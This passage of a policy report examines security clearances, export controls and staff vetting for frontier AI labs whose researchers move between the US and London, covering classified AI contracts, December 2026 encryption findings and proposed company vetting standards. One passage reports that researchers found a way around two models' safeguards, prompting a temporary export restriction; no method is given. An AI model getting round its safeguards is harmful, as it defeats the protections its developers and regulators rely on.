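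The approved organisations form the "authorised user community". By October 2025 it had roughly 250 British members and about 600 Australian ones, according to Samira Braund of ADS. She said Australia had looked at how to carry over firms from its earlier defence trade treaty with the US. Some British applications had taken four to six months, but she thought the wait had fallen to about a month.

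The exemption has large gaps. Each country keeps a list of excluded technologies that still need a licence or other approval. The American list includes nuclear propulsion, so the AUKUS submarine's reactor is transferred under a treaty between governments instead. ADS added that British firms still had to apply for a separate British security approval, which had become more complicated and was especially difficult for small companies. By September 2025, researchers and companies were asking the governments to make more items eligible, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum UK Parliament Hears* (2025).

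Fred Thomas, another MP on the committee, said companies kept telling him that they might be on the approved list but still could not "really do anything". Pollard called the reform "hugely successful". The exemption had been running for little more than a year when they spoke, and ADS had said that spring that it was too early to tell. The exemption has at least given companies a new legal route, but there is no comparable new route for clearances.

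Part of the reason is that officials can list items, exempt most of them, hold back the most sensitive and change the list later. But a clearance is a judgement about a person, who can change, so a country that recognised another country's clearances would rely on that country to notice and report new problems for as long as the person had access.

The export reform also required less of the American security agencies. Congress changed the law, the State Department rewrote its rules, and each country kept vetting its own people. Recognizing British or Australian clearances would require every American agency that controls classified information to accept those countries' vetting decisions. American agencies still don't reliably accept each other's clearances, even though a directive requires them to.

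There has also been less pressure to reform clearances than export licences. Companies had complained about licences for decades and could point to the delays. Few engineers have needed to move so far, and both Carlier and Pollard said the present system could cope with them, so ministers have little reason to start a long argument with Washington.

The governments may not want people to move too freely anyway. Britain gains a customer when a British firm sells a pump to Adelaide, but if the engineer who designed it settles there, the shipyard at Barrow has to find a replacement. Lovegrove wanted to make sure that a visa would not draw people with scarce skills out of Britain, although he had seen little sign of an exodus so far. Gardner said the Australians shared the concern, because their submarine programme depends on Britain's staying ahead of it.

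## Which work at frontier AI labs needs a clearance in either country?

Most work at frontier labs needs no clearance in either country. People need one when they handle a government's secrets, for example when maintaining a model on a classified network. In December 2026 the US was reportedly considering whether to also require clearances for some research into breaking encryption, which could bar many London staff from work they can do now.

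| Work | Does it need a clearance? |
|---|---|
| Training a model on the company's own data | No |
| Sending the weights to the London office | No, but export rules apply |
| Maintaining a model on a US classified network | Yes, a US one |
| Reading secret documents that officials give the model | Yes, and a need to know |
| Giving a government institute a model for unclassified tests | No |
| Seeing a classified test or its results | Yes |
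| Looking for weaknesses in encryption | Not normally, but the US may change this |

### What the labs do in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and is by far the largest lab there. It began as a British company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In February 2026 it employed around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

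DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company, Alphabet, is American. A DeepMind researcher who moves from California to headquarters is therefore leaving the United States. The London headquarters can't hold a US facility clearance, so Google has to do any classified American work through an American part of the company.

OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London in February. By April it had about 200 staff there across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The permanent office will have room for 544. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said London staff would "own key components" of its most advanced research. These staff had already worked on GPT-5.2 and the coding tool Codex, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*.

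Anthropic has more than 200 people in London, including about 60 AI safety researchers, according to TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) reported in April that its new office at Regent's Place has room for around 800.

Smaller companies are coming to London too. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, planned a headquarters there. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times the total for 2025.

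London staff help build the models as well as sell them to British customers. Some of those models are later used on classified US data that the people who built them may not be cleared to see.

### Classified work for the two governments

The labs need cleared staff mainly because they sell models to US defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It limited access to people who work in classified environments. A month later the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

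The department's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks.

This kind of work will probably grow, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed defence and intelligence bodies to bring in models from several vendors. But a contract's size is a poor guide to how many people need clearances, because a few engineers can maintain a model that thousands of officials use.

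Suppose an intelligence agency in Virginia buys a model that a lab's researchers in San Francisco and London trained together:

1. The lab trains the model on its own data. Nobody needs a clearance.
2. The lab copies the weights to the agency's classified network. The engineers who install and maintain this copy need US clearances, so they will almost always be US citizens.
3. Officials give the model secret documents. Anyone at the lab who reads those documents, or answers based on them, needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know.
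4. The model starts to make an odd mistake. The researcher who best understands that part of the model is British and works in London, so she can't look at the records. She can still help if a cleared colleague reproduces the mistake using invented documents.

The lab's original weights stay unclassified. If the agency trained its own copy further on secret documents, it would presumably have to classify the new weights, because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

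Less is public about comparable work in Britain. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to supply the Ministry of Defence with cloud computing that can run without a connection to the public internet. The contract is with Google's cloud business, so it doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers do classified work.

### Government testing and the British memoranda

The UK government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are voluntary statements of what the government and each company hope to do together. The OpenAI memorandum lists defence and security among the areas where the government might use AI. A memorandum doesn't by itself give a lab grounds to have anyone vetted, though a later contract for a secret defence project could.

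Much of the practical cooperation goes through the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. It was evaluating the latest models in October 2026, after working with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government had also run two pilots that used AI to help find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems. A lab engineer who worked on those systems as a contractor would need at least the BPSS, and probably more if the systems held secrets.

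Most public information about clearances at the institute concerns its own recruits. In job advertisements, the institute has required the BPSS, strongly preferred people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, and warned that some roles need further vetting. Since neither check allows regular access to SECRET material, much of the testing is probably unclassified or at OFFICIAL. If so, a lab employee who explains a model to the testers would need no clearance.

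The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing in the US is more likely to involve secrets, since the June 2026 executive order created a classified benchmarking process. A lab can hand over a model for benchmarking without cleared staff, but an employee would need a clearance to learn which classified questions the model had answered.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, may also be more involved in testing than the public knew. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models closely and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or his sources, so the extent of this involvement is hard to judge. If he is right, a lab with no cleared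 staff might learn that the government objected to a model but not why.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, but do not extend to the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat.

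Two days earlier, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause or a team. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods.

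It is not certain that all the labs paused. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked them to, but that it was unclear whether all had. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Geo News. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

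On 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same day, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The NSA therefore probably did make some request, though its exact terms are not public.

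The same Reuters story reported that the NSA was considering going further. Its proposals included:

- US clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- A first look for the NSA at any significant findings
- Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI

The agency had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The US often requires clearances for private employees doing sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

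### Are the findings classified?

Any company can restrict a file to ten employees, whatever their nationality and whether or not a government has vetted them, but this does not make the file classified. Classification adds requirements for clearances and approved buildings, backed by criminal penalties.

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows American officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. If a lab's researchers found a weakness while testing their own model without a government contract, their findings would seem to fall outside this rule. An NSA report on the same weakness could still be classified, while the lab's own account might remain company property.

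Further research might be treated differently. If the small team worked for the NSA under a classified contract, it would be producing its results for the government, and the NSA could classify them from the start. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency heard of the discovery from its US partner "through classified channels", according to Martin's paraphrase in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms affected. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has exchanged secrets with the NSA for decades. Some British officials may therefore know more about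 a lab's discovery than the lab's staff in London.

### Could London staff belong to the small team?

The answer depends on whether the NSA requires clearances. If its request is informal and the work is unclassified, a lab could include a cryptographer in London, as long as export rules let it share the research with her. The NSA might object, but she would not be breaking any clearance rule.

If the team needs US clearances, a British member would be excluded unless the government made an exception. DV would not meet the requirement, and a Limited Access Authorization does not cover work abroad.

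An American in London who kept her US clearance would have a better chance, but she would have to work at a site under US government control. Such a site may not have enough computing power to search for weaknesses with a frontier model. The lab would probably find it easier to move her back to the US.

A British team could also work on the same problem for the British government, with SC or DV clearance depending on the contract. The US would have to agree to release any American findings the team needed. This would use the existing relationship between the NSA and GCHQ, but it would be a separate government project that a lab could not arrange by moving staff between offices.

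The matter remains unsettled because it is not publicly known whether the team exists, who is on it, whether its members need clearances, or whether anyone in London helped find the weaknesses. It is also unclear whether the NSA's proposals would bind DeepMind. DeepMind's American parent reportedly paused its cryptography research, but the London researchers work under British law.

The proposed rules could hurt the labs. Reuters noted that American AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to Americans. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates.

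Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The joint statement supports him somewhat, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third might well do the same. But US intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. Limiting the work to a few vetted people would make insider theft less likely, even if it couldn't stop a rival from making the same discovery on its own.

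### Why ordinary weights and training methods lie outside the system

Ordinary model weights and training methods are company property, so neither country's clearance system covers them, even if a lab marks its weights SECRET. This would remain true if the NSA adopted every proposal that Reuters described, because those proposals concern encryption, which is a small part of what the labs study. Someone who designs a training run, improves a coding model or tests whether a model deceives its users would still need a clearance only if that work involved government secrets.

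The labs don't publish how many of their employees hold clearances. Given the kinds of work that need one, probably only a small minority do, mostly in the American teams that serve the government. Most of the roughly 2,400 people the three largest labs employ in Britain can probably do their whole job without a clearance.

Companies can still screen their own staff, restrict who may copy the weights and watch for unusual access. They make these decisions themselves, and a government clearance doesn't replace them. A lab may let a researcher in London whom no government has vetted work with its most valuable weights, and refuse access to a colleague in San Francisco who holds a Top Secret clearance.

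## Could the existing channels serve researchers who move between the US and London?

The existing channels can serve a few cleared people who have a definite government task, but they work badly for a whole research group whose members hold many nationalities. Most moves between a lab's offices involve no government secrets and don't need these channels, so a lab should work out what kind of move it is planning before starting any paperwork.

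### Six questions about any move

1. Whose information is it? If the company produced it for its own business, only export controls and the company's own access rules matter.
2. Is it classified, and by which government?
3. Which contract or programme requires this person to see it? If there isn't one, neither government will vet her for it.
4. What nationality, or nationalities, does she hold?
5. Who employs her, and in which country?
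6. Where will the material sit while she uses it?

Whether information is classified can depend on the country. OFFICIAL is the lowest tier of the British system, but other governments handle OFFICIAL papers as unclassified. If a lab holds OFFICIAL test results in London as a British government contractor, its staff in San Francisco could read them without a clearance. However, under the UK Government's 2020 guide, the lab would usually need the responsible department's approval to send them there.

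The US also has a category between company property and classified information, called controlled unclassified information. It covers material that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds, and that a law or policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes anything in a company's own systems that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. Commercial model weights therefore fall outside this category too, but it might cover a report that a lab writes for a US agency.

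"Contract" also has a wide meaning in the same regulations, where a classified contract can be a licence, a grant or another agreement. The rules apply even during negotiations, and they extend to joint research agreements with federal laboratories. A lab could therefore have a classified contract even if it sees its work with the government as only a research partnership.

DCSA bars Americans who work for the lab as consultants, though not its employees, from assignments abroad that require classified access. The security rules also apply to people whose work involves no secrets if the company can't reasonably keep them from seeing or overhearing classified information in the building.

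### Five cases

An American engineer with a Secret clearance goes to London to work on a US contract and stays on the American payroll. Her only difficulty is finding a place to do the classified work. She can do it at an embassy or base that agrees to host her, but not at the lab's office, so the posting depends more on the host's desk space and computing equipment than on her vetting.

A British researcher with DV clearance who takes a job at a San Francisco lab is unlikely to get access to US classified information, because of both his nationality and his new employer. The lab should plan as if he never will. In the rare case that it gets him a Limited Access Authorization, the arrangement will be easily disrupted, and the lab must tell DCSA even if only the contract number changes.

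If a British researcher in the London office already holds SC and needs to attend one classified meeting at headquarters, she can use the visit system, which governments designed for such trips. Her main obstacle is the wait. But most London lab staff probably have no clearance, and an invitation from their own head office won't get them one.

If an Indian citizen has worked in London for six years, a British department could sponsor him for SC and let him work on British SECRET material. A British assurance would not be enough for American material, because the US would also have to agree to disclose it to an Indian citizen, and a lab shouldn't count on that.

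Any of these four people can use the lab's unclassified weights in either office, if the company gives them access and export controls permit it.

| Move | Can the person see government secrets? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared American sent to London for a US contract | Yes, at a site under US government control | Location |
| Briton with DV hired in San Francisco | Almost never | Nationality and employer |
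| Briton with SC visiting headquarters for one meeting | Yes, if the US approves the disclosure | The programme behind the meeting |
| Indian citizen working in London | British ones possibly, American ones very unlikely | Nationality, and whose information it is |
| Any of them using unclassified weights | No secrets involved | Company rules and export controls |

### Do export controls stop foreign staff from using the weights?

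At present they mostly don't, though for eighteen days in June 2026 they did at one lab.

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the person has held citizenship or permanent residency in more than one country, the most recent one counts. An Indian citizen who later settled permanently in Britain would apparently count as British for this purpose. The rules for classified information are stricter, since a second nationality can be a problem no matter how long ago the person acquired it.

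What counts as a release is less clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an employee who works directly with model weights probably receives technology in the legal sense. An employee who only sends the model prompts probably does not, because she never sees its weights, design or source code. The essay compares her to someone who receives a compiled program. That person might be able to reconstruct some of the source code with great effort, but the rules don't treat giving them the program as a deemed export.

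The main counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If people can copy much of a model's ability this way, just letting them use the model gives away something valuable. The distinction between working on a model's weights and using the model matters a good deal for a London office, because studying or modifying the weights is riskier than using the finished model to write code.

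The US first tried to control model weights themselves in January 2025. A new rule required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The rule had exceptions, and the government expected to approve licences for a list of allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

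On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter followed a report that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified a recall, but it complied. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was removing both models for every user.

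Lutnick loosened the controls on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

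It is doubtful whether he had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, but the withdrawal may mean that no court ever has to decide the question. There is less doubt where staff handle the weights themselves, so this gives labs little reassurance.

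The department rescinded the 2025 controls, effective 19 November, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips in other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also deletes the entry for model weights from the control list.

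As of December 2026, a lab can apparently send ordinary weights to its London office, or let a British colleague in California work on them, without a licence specific to weights. General restrictions still apply, such as those on exports for military intelligence in China and Russia.

A lab can't be sure this will last through a two-year posting. The department can send another letter without consulting widely first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

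### How long does vetting take?

The US government publishes average clearance times for contractors' staff, while the British government publishes targets and says that it meets them.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported average US clearance times for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days, made up of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. At both levels, the decision took longer than the investigation.

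The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter official times, 60 days for the higher level of investigation and 40 for the lower. These figures exclude the time taken to reach a decision and the slowest tenth of cases. If both sets of figures described the same people, the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations would have to average about 430 days to bring the overall average up to 97. This is only a rough guide, because one set covers contractors and the other covers everyone DCSA investigates. But a researcher who has lived in several countries is more likely than most to be among the slow cases.

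For Britain, the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* gives the 2023 targets as completing 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. In April 2022, UKSV completed 7% of DV cases on time, and that September it completed 15% of SC cases on time. UKSV's recovery programme reached its final milestone in April 2024, and ministers now describe the service as stable.

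This is hard to check from outside. When an MP asked in November 2025 how long each clearance took on average, the minister Dan Jarvis answered that UKSV was meeting its targets (Cabinet Office, *Vetting*, 2025). Asked in April 2026 about the longest waits, he declined to give details (Cabinet Office, *Defence*, 2026). The Home Office does tell applicants, in *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?*, that 75% of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days. The Institute for Government warns that DV can take over six months.

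The labs don't appear to publish how often researchers change projects or offices, so the table below uses two assumed project lengths. It shows how much of each project would remain when the clearance was granted if the lab applied on the first day.

| Clearance | Latest figure | Left of a six-month project | Left of a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 25 days (target for 85% of cases) | About 5 months | About 11 months |
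| DV | 95 days (target for 85% of cases) | About 3 months | About 9 months |
| US Secret | 197 days (average) | Nothing | About 5½ months |
| US Top Secret | 243 days (average) | Nothing | About 4 months |

The British rows are probably too optimistic. They are based on the assumption that UKSV still has the same targets and counts calendar days. If it counts working days, 95 days is more than four months.

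The wait matters less for someone who stays cleared, because a new project doesn't normally require new vetting. The Performance Accountability Council reports that it takes up to two days to accept an already vetted person who moves within the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. But contractors complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert about a possible problem, raised by its automated checks, can stop an employee from joining a new programme, and that nobody can tell them how long the alert will last. ClearanceJobs notes that cases drag on when the government has trouble contacting the person. That could easily happen with an American who has recently moved to London.

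Researchers who move between offices face a separate delay, because a visit request takes six or seven weeks, depending on the direction. A researcher who crosses the Atlantic every month can apply for recurring visits and wait only once a year. A London researcher who starts without SC would need about three months to reach her first meeting at headquarters, assuming she has a sponsor and both the clearance and the visit request are completed on time.

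### How many researchers would nationality exclude?

The labs don't appear to publish their researchers' nationalities either, so any number here is a guess built on assumptions.

London is the simpler case because most lab staff there probably could not hold a US clearance, as they are not US citizens. The three largest labs employ roughly 2,400 people in Britain. If one in ten were a US citizen, about 2,160 would be ineligible. The true share of Americans may be higher or lower, but most staff would be ineligible unless it were more than half.

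How a lab forms its teams matters more in the United States. The table shows the chance that everyone in a research group would be a US citizen, and so at least eligible to apply for a clearance, if the lab had formed its groups without considering nationality.

| People in the group | If one in five lab researchers is not a US citizen | If two in five are not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% |
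| 30 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Even a modest share of foreign researchers would make it very unlikely that an existing group of thirty could move onto classified work together. The group would lose, on average, six members under the lower assumption and twelve under the higher one. It would lose more if some of the Americans failed or declined vetting.

Dual nationality reduces the problem, because a British-American researcher counts as a US citizen for this purpose. Permanent residency does not help, although the licence requirement that Anthropic faced in June did not cover permanent residents.

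### Small teams and whole groups

A lab that supplies a model to an intelligence agency may need only a handful of staff who can see secrets, and the present system is tolerable for a group that small. Within the limits of job-discrimination law, the lab can choose researchers who are already cleared or likely to qualify from a staff of several hundred. The long wait for clearance comes once, at the start, and everyone else can keep working on the model without seeing the agency's documents.

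Britain can also speed up a few cases. Departments could ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3% of their requests, and the National Audit Office found that UKSV came closer to its target on these even when ordinary cases were badly delayed. This could help a team that urgently needs one British expert, but not a lab that wants to clear many staff at once.

Small teams are vulnerable because they depend on very few people. If a lab has two cleared engineers in London and one resigns, clearing a replacement from scratch at Top Secret may take eight months. A sensible lab would clear a few more people than it needs on an average day, but it can clear only as many as its contracts justify.

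Whole research groups have different problems, which faster vetting would not fix. They work by sharing results freely, so if six of thirty people can't see a classified result, the other twenty-four have to hold separate meetings, keep separate notes and remember what they may not mention to the rest. The London members can't run the experiment from their own office, because the data would have to stay on equipment at an approved site. Some of the people the group needs most might never be able to qualify for clearance.

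Whole groups don't need clearances today, because almost nothing they do is classified. This is the best defence of the existing channels, but it holds only as long as governments leave most frontier research unclassified. The NSA has reportedly proposed wider restrictions on cryptography research.

The June episode suggests what a wider restriction might look like. In his first letter, Lutnick shut out all of Anthropic's foreign staff at once. Two weeks later, in his second, he let them back in to Mythos 5 as a group because they worked for Anthropic. If he had readmitted only people with US clearances, none of those employees could have qualified, however long they waited.

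## What arrangements could fill the gap?

A frontier lab could vet its staff to one standard in San Francisco and London without asking either government. This would help the lab decide who may handle its model weights, but it wouldn't give staff access to classified information. AI security researchers have worked out this option in some detail.

Any other option needs governments to act. Britain and the United States could accept each other's lighter checks for some purposes, or agree special rules for a named AI project. They could also sign a treaty for one multinational company, as they did with Germany and the Netherlands for the uranium enrichment firm Urenco. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed any of these schemes for staff who move between a lab's offices.

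| Option | What it would require | Who would have to agree | Whom it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common company vetting | The same standard of checks and monitoring in both offices | The lab, within employment and privacy law | People who refuse the checks, or whose past the lab can't verify |
| Accepting each other's lighter checks | A decision on which checks count, and for what | Both governments | Anyone who needs classified information |
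| An agreement for named AI projects | Approved people and buildings, and lasting assurances | Both governments and the lab | Probably citizens of other countries |
| A treaty for one company | Permanent government control of its technology | Both governments, the company and perhaps legislatures | Other labs, and probably many foreign staff |

### Common vetting by the company

Most work on this subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that defines five security levels. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND thought no lab could yet reach SL5.

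At SL2, employees get security training and simulated phishing emails, but RAND did not design this level to stop insiders. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats and limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights over a connection too slow to extract a full copy. Up to 50 may work on them directly inside an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. SL5 protection should match US requirements for Top Secret and SCI material.

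These limits seem to apply to the whole company, so a London researcher with direct access would take a place that a colleague in San Francisco could have used. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind the models. Labs find these harder to guard than weights, because researchers carry them in their heads and may let them slip in conversation. At the fourth level, staff report their relationships, follow strict rules on international travel and take compulsory holidays, which give a stand-in a chance to notice anything odd. At the fifth, people with access to certain techniques need a clearance "or an equivalent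 verification process". They can't work on those techniques remotely, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on site. A lab could hardly rotate researchers between California and London under those rules. (The report describes what each level would take, without recommending that labs adopt it.)

The most detailed plan for company vetting comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from frontier labs. In a draft of March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels:

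- At every level, staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire that Americans complete for a clearance. The company checks it using sources that private employers can lawfully consult.
- At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their referees.
- From the third level, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also tell the company when they travel.
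- At the fifth level, some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

The company would rescreen people every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level, far more often than Britain formally reviews an SC.

### Could one standard serve both offices?

One standard could probably serve both offices if it set out what the lab needs to know about a person and let each office use the records available locally. The Task Force's draft doesn't yet explain how to do this. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and international offices among their open questions.

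A company can't search police or intelligence files, and the records it can search differ from country to country. It may find decades of addresses, employers and court records for an engineer who has always lived in California, but much less for a colleague in London who grew up in Lagos. If the company demands the same documents from both, the London colleague may fail the check for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the company can trust her.

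The draft would also be demanding for a London office. It allows a protected network to run across several sites, including offices far from the data centre, so London could in principle join. But people may use the network only inside secure zones, which the lab must build to standards adapted from those for American SCI facilities. Only staff at the fifth sensitivity level may enter without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Read literally, the draft would require the most thorough vetting for almost any London researcher who used the network regularly.

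Employment law complicates vetting even within the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry and get the person's written consent. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

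The US government could do part of the vetting. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists vetting among the ways agencies may help willing labs. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation, which would resemble a security assurance. But a London office would need similar help from the British government, or the lab could end up trusting its staff in the two countries on quite different evidence.

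*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes two ways for government to go further. It could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second seems better suited to a lab with many foreign staff, because it need not exclude them from the start. The experts consulted for the paper ranked adapted government checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not put them among the ten most important priorities. The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to labs.

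Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that DCSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, develop the screening together. It accepts that this may require exemptions from employment law and cites US nuclear regulation as a precedent. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly has guidance on pre-employment screening and national security vetting at civil nuclear companies, including a separate form for checking non-British citizens. Both countries therefore have some experience of setting vetting rules for a private industry that handles dangerous technology.

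### What vetting can't do

Even government vetting does not stop every insider, and a company has fewer powers to vet its staff than a government agency does. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history.

RAND also points out that foreign agents don't have to tell an employee who they work for. If she thinks AI is advancing too fast, they can pose as campaigners who want to slow it down. She might pass every check and later help a foreign state without knowing it.

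The vetting files would themselves be worth stealing. Hackers based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that affected tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the government's security vetting questionnaire. A lab's private questionnaires would be a much smaller collection, but a foreign agency could use them to learn which people with access to the model weights had debts or relatives abroad.

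A lab therefore needs protections that still work if it has trusted the wrong person, such as a network connection too slow for someone to steal the weights over it. The head of the SL5 Task Force estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will ever be enough against the most capable states, and say labs may need government help.

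### Why not limit access to citizens?

A lab might be tempted to save itself the trouble by reserving sensitive jobs for citizens, but the law in both countries limits this.

The US Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to favour citizens over certain other workers, including refugees and many green card holders, when hiring or dismissing people. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A lab can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a US clearance, but not simply to protect its own model weights. People on temporary work visas have less protection under this law, though other US law forbids discrimination based on national origin.

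In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a lab that let only British and American staff in London work on a model would normally be discriminating unlawfully. The Act has exceptions for some nationality rules that other laws authorise and for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. A lab might rely on the national security exception, but it would probably have to explain why it couldn't check people individually instead.

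Under a citizenship rule, the labs would also lose many of their best people. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. Just Security also relays a report by The Information that Trump administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the June 2026 executive order.

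Just Security would prefer labs to judge people by their conduct and contacts rather than their nationality, with the deepest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. But it accepts that nationality will sometimes be the deciding factor. US policy is to refuse arms export licences for Chinese nationals, so labs may have to exclude them from tests designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model.

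### Accepting each other's lighter checks

The 2011 note on unclassified defence items shows that the US government has already accepted the BPSS, a British check that falls short of a clearance, though only for a narrow purpose. The US rule behind that decision covers "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing links with their agents or business ties. The BPSS mainly covers other things, so the US accepted a check that didn't closely match its own rule.

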